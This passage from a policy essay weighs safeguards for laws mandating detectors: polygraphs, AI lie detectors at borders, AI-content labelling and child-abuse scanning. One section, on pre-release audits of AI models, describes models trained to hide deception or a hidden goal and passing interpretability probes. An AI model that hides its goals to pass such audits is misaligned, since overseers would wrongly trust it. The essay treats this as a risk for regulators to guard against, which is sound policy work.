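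Independent testing costs more than an audit alone. Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), written by the consultancy PUBLIC, estimates first-year costs of £1.2 million to £9.3 million for a scheme that includes testing and £233,000 to £1.8 million for one with only an audit. Setting up the scheme with testing would take 6 to 14 months and assessing a detector another 4 to 9, so the first assessment might not finish for almost two years. Even the highest cost estimate is a small fraction of the $900 million the airport programme had cost by 2013.

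Publishing error rates for each group would show whether a detector often wrongly flags one kind of person, but it would also require a larger study. To be reasonably sure that a detector wrongly flags fewer than 1 percent of truthful people in a group, researchers need to test about 300 of them with no false alarms. For ten language groups, they would need about 3,000 people. A government that finds this too expensive can limit the mandate to groups for which it has results.

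The expected base rate will often be a guess, so the agency should publish a range. Even from a rough range, legislators could tell whether most flags will be right or nearly all of them wrong, which they could never learn from the average accuracy of a screening polygraph. With the same figures, a minister can choose a threshold openly instead of leaving the choice to a vendor or an examiner. Publishing the threshold can help people evade a detector, so a law could let the agency withhold technical details from the public but not from the independent tester.

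### Acting on a score

A rule against acting on a score alone is weak if the suspicion that led to the test counts as additional evidence, as it can under the 1988 polygraph law. The wording in the table is stricter because it requires the other evidence to be enough without the score.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a defendant's complaint about a computer-generated risk score, partly on the ground that the judge would have imposed the same sentence without it. If so, there was little reason to consult the score. Under the strict rule, a detector can still help investigators decide where to look, but it has no proper role in decisions, such as sentencing, that no investigation will follow.

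Lawmakers often require a human to review a detector's result, but this helps only if the reviewer can check the result independently. The European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) lets messaging and webmail services scan for child sexual abuse. Before a service reports newly found material to the police, a person must confirm what it is, which they can do by looking at the picture. A border officer who reviews a lie detector's score cannot tell by looking at a traveller whether they lied, so the officer may simply accept the score.

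An appeal is not an effective safeguard if the person hearing it defers to the detector's score. In *Fazliyski v. Bulgaria* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of the right to a fair hearing because the decision-makers had treated a polygraph result as binding and refused to scrutinise it. At Adelphi University, Orion Newby's appeal went to the officer who had already found against him.

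Appeals take staff time. If a platform wrongly labelled 100,000 videos as fake and one owner in ten appealed, reviewers who spent ten minutes on each case would need almost 1,700 hours. A platform can reduce this work by raising its threshold for labelling a video as fake, so appeals give it a useful reason to avoid false alarms. Security agencies will object that disclosure helps spies, and sometimes it will. They could instead give the full record to a security-cleared lawyer who acts for the employee.

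The rule against giving credit for a pass is meant to prevent a repeat of the Aldrich Ames case, where two passed polygraph tests falsely reassured the CIA. Agencies may resist this safeguard more than any other, because a detector is more attractive to buy if it lets them cut other checks. A law could allow those cuts later, once a trial has shown how many true cases the detector misses.

### Once the mandate is running

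Agencies have often defended the polygraph by counting admissions. Counting verified outcomes is harder, because the agency has to investigate some of the people who passed as well as those who failed. Even then, it learns little when true cases are rare. If one traveller in 1,000 is a smuggler, a random sample of 1,000 people who passed will probably contain one smuggler or none. The agency can supplement the sample by sending in volunteers with hidden packages and counting how many the detector flags. This provides known true cases at low cost, though volunteers may behave differently from smugglers.

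AI detectors also need retesting far more often than polygraphs. The feasibility study for Ofcom discusses a proposal to let accreditation last four years, and suggests that a significantly updated version might need fresh approval before Ofcom could require its use. Four years is too long for AI detectors, because the generators whose output they have to recognise change within months. But a full assessment after every update would discourage developers from fixing mistakes. A short test on a fixed, secret set of examples could cover small changes, with a full assessment if the results changed.

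The EU's recent experience shows both the benefits and the drawbacks of automatic expiry. An earlier version of its rules on scanning for child abuse was due to expire on 3 April 2026. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) records that members rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228. They had earlier supported a shorter, narrower extension, but talks with the member states failed. The expiry date forced legislators to reconsider how much scanning they wanted, which an open-ended law would not have done.

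Services then lost their legal basis for voluntary scanning. The EU restored it in July, and CADE's *EU extends interim rules for voluntary detection of online child sexual abuse* reports that the new rules last until 2028. In *EU Failure on Child Safety*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that works against child abuse images, treats the gap as a failure to protect children and calls for a permanent law.

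The old law required the European Commission to report on whether better technology was reducing false positives. Legislators could renew the law or let it lapse, whatever the report found. A better clause would require an independent report a year before expiry and allow one six-month extension if the report or the vote came late. The new EU law requires services to publish figures on their false positives every year, which should provide more evidence for the next debate.

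Britain limits how long each order to use a particular detector can last, but the power to issue such orders does not expire. An order can last no more than 36 months, and Ofcom must review the platform's compliance before the order ends. The Energy Department's polygraph mandate also had a repeal clause, but the repeal did not depend on evidence about whether the polygraph worked.

### An AI lie detector at a border

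A law might require every foreign visitor to answer questions by webcam before travelling, while software scores the visitor's face and voice. The safeguards that matter most would be validating the software where it will be used, testing it independently and accounting for the base rate of lying, because the test would reach millions of people, almost all of them honest.

If one visitor in 1,000 is a smuggler and the detector catches three quarters of smugglers, at least half of its flags will be right only if it wrongly flags no more than about one honest visitor in 1,300. The reported accuracy of iBorderCtrl suggests that it wrongly flags closer to one in four. To show that a detector met the 1-in-1,300 limit, researchers would have to test about 4,000 honest travellers without a false alarm, more than 100 times as many people as iBorderCtrl's developers tested.

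A detector with iBorderCtrl's reported accuracy could still help choose whose bags to search, because smugglers would be three times as common among the visitors it flagged as among all visitors. That benefit would disappear if the accuracy did not hold up at a real border, and honest visitors from some countries might face far more searches than those from others.

A ban on operational use, with an exception for trials, would be better than a mandate. In a trial, officers could search everyone the software flagged and a random sample of those it cleared, without knowing which group each traveller belonged to. This would avoid the flaw in the 2011 airport study. The scores should not go on any traveller's record, and regular use should require a new law.

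Such a trial could validate the detector for smuggling but not for terrorism, because researchers would have almost no known terrorists to test. GAO cites a 2008 report by the National Academy of Sciences, which found no scientific support for linking behavioural and bodily signs to terrorist intent. Later safeguards cannot make up for this lack of validation, because an officer who interviews a flagged visitor has no better way to detect terrorist intent, and the visitor cannot prove on appeal that they have none.

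Legislators should also ask whether they need the detector. Before Ofcom can order a platform to use accredited software, it must obtain an expert's report and consider whether less intrusive measures could significantly reduce the illegal material. At a border, officers can check a passport against a database or search a bag, and both methods produce evidence a traveller can dispute.

### A platform's duty to label AI content

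A law that requires platforms to label AI-made images, audio and video can rely on much better evidence, because researchers can obtain any number of files whose origin they know. The most important safeguards are published error rates, a public threshold for applying the label, appeals and frequent retesting. Someone who filmed a real crime needs a quick way to remove a false label. Frequent retesting is needed because last year's test is little evidence of how well a detector works on this year's generators.

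The law shouldn't name a tool. It could require platforms to label a stated share of AI-made files and wrongly label no more than, say, one genuine file in 100,000, using any sound method. A platform might read watermarks and signed records where they exist, and infer AI origin only when a detector meets the limit. With ten million genuine uploads, that limit would allow at most 100 false labels. The regulator could check compliance by uploading files of known origin from ordinary accounts. To be reasonably confident that a platform met the limit, it would need to upload about 300,000 genuine files and find no false labels. A test of that size is feasible for video but would be impossible for lie detection.

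The test files should resemble what people upload. Ofcom makes a similar point about software that scans for illegal material, since most of the content it scans will be harmless. If half of a regulator's test files were fakes, a detector's flags could look far more trustworthy than they would be on a platform where fakes were rare.

Britain's scheme shows that naming technology in a law is difficult. The company Cyacomb suggested that Ofcom could approve a whole type of technology, such as software that compares files with a list of known illegal images. Ofcom decided to approve individual products, because approving a type could undermine the check that each developer had tested its own product. Ofcom is right about that, but a list of approved products can keep an outdated one in use. A law that requires a result instead avoids both problems, because the regulator tests the labels that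 users see.

Its main weakness is that a platform might do well on average but badly on something important, such as cloned voices in election recordings, so the regulator should set separate limits for different kinds of content. The rule against giving credit for a pass also applies. A platform shouldn't describe an unlabelled video as genuine, because its maker may have removed the watermark.

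### An audit before a model's release

A law might bar a company from releasing its most capable AI models until an auditor has examined their internal states and found no sign of deception. False alarms would do less harm here than at a border, because the result would be a delayed product, not a detained person. The greater danger is that a deceptive model passes and people wrongly trust it, since the probes tested so far do much worse on models trained to hide something.

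The most important safeguards are independent testing, retesting after further training, and a rule that a pass may not replace other checks. If a clean audit let a developer skip ordinary safety tests or reduce monitoring, the law might make a dangerous release more likely. A pass could offer only limited reassurance. For example, if a model had a 5 percent chance of having a hidden goal, and the audit detected 60 percent of such goals and raised a false alarm on 10 percent of sound models, a pass would lower that chance only to about 2.3 percent. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for an actual release.

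A law can still require an examination of a model's internals without giving the result legal force. Developers would have to give independent auditors access to those internals and then show, by any sound method, that the risk of release was acceptably low. The auditors' findings would be one part of the evidence, alongside tests of the model's behaviour and plans for monitoring it. This would also avoid tying the law to linear probes or any other current technique.

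Governments could run blind trials of the auditors. A testing body would give them a mix of ordinary models and models with planted flaws, without telling them which were which, and publish how many flaws they found and how many sound models they wrongly flagged. Medical and forensic laboratories take similar proficiency tests. Good results on planted flaws would not prove that the auditors could find a goal that arose by itself, but poor results would be a reason not to rely on them. The trials would need skilled staff and expensive computing. Developers could fund them through a levy paid to the testing body, so that no company chose or paid its own examiner.

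### The case for moving faster

Waiting for evidence that a test works can cause severe harm. In 2005, an FBI special agent named Warner asked whether a parent whose child had been abducted would tell the police not to give a suspect a polygraph test and to find the child another way. Few parents would. If one of ten suspects was the kidnapper and the test had the accuracy that Honts and colleagues calculated, a suspect who failed would have a 38 percent chance of being guilty, up from 10 percent before the test. In an emergency, that could help detectives decide whom to investigate first.

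But the kidnapper would also have a 12 percent chance of passing, so detectives who ruled out everyone who passed could fail to save the child. Warner's example supports letting investigators use a weak clue when they have a known crime, few suspects and little time, but not requiring thousands of people to take the test when there is no known crime, or penalizing anyone for the result. A law could allow such emergency use while a longer study continues, as long as investigators keep following other leads.

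Human judgement is also poor, which weakens any argument for leaving decisions to people. People do little better than chance at spotting lies, and GAO found that the rates at which airport officers referred passengers for extra screening varied widely across airports. The law therefore shouldn't require a detector to be perfect, only to beat the procedure it would replace in a trial that compares the two.

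That concession doesn't justify replacing one unreliable way of judging honesty with another. If officers can't tell who is lying, an agency can have them check documents and bags instead. A program installed at every airport can also repeat the same mistake about the same kind of traveller, whereas an officer's mistakes affect only the people that officer screens.

The argument from deterrence is harder to answer because these safeguards could weaken the deterrent. If people believe that a detector catches most liars, some will not lie. Publishing the real error rates may destroy that belief and some of the benefit that British probation officers saw when offenders disclosed more. A government should accept that loss, because it cannot give people a real appeal against a detector while hiding how often the detector is wrong. It can also deter people without exaggerating a detector's accuracy,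 for example through random searches that find contraband.

Early mandates can help fund better detectors by creating a market for them, since companies have little reason to develop a tool that nobody will buy. But a mandate can also guarantee sales to a developer whose product does not improve. Decades of government demand did not make the polygraph measurably more accurate.

Governments can pay to improve detectors without using unproven ones on the public. Under the Online Safety Act, Ofcom can order a platform to make its best efforts to develop or obtain technology that detects child abuse and meets the minimum standards. This creates demand for research, and the standards still apply to the finished product. A government could also promise to buy a detector once an independent test shows that it meets a stated error rate, as donors have done to encourage vaccine development. Developers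 would then have a reason to reduce errors before the first sale.
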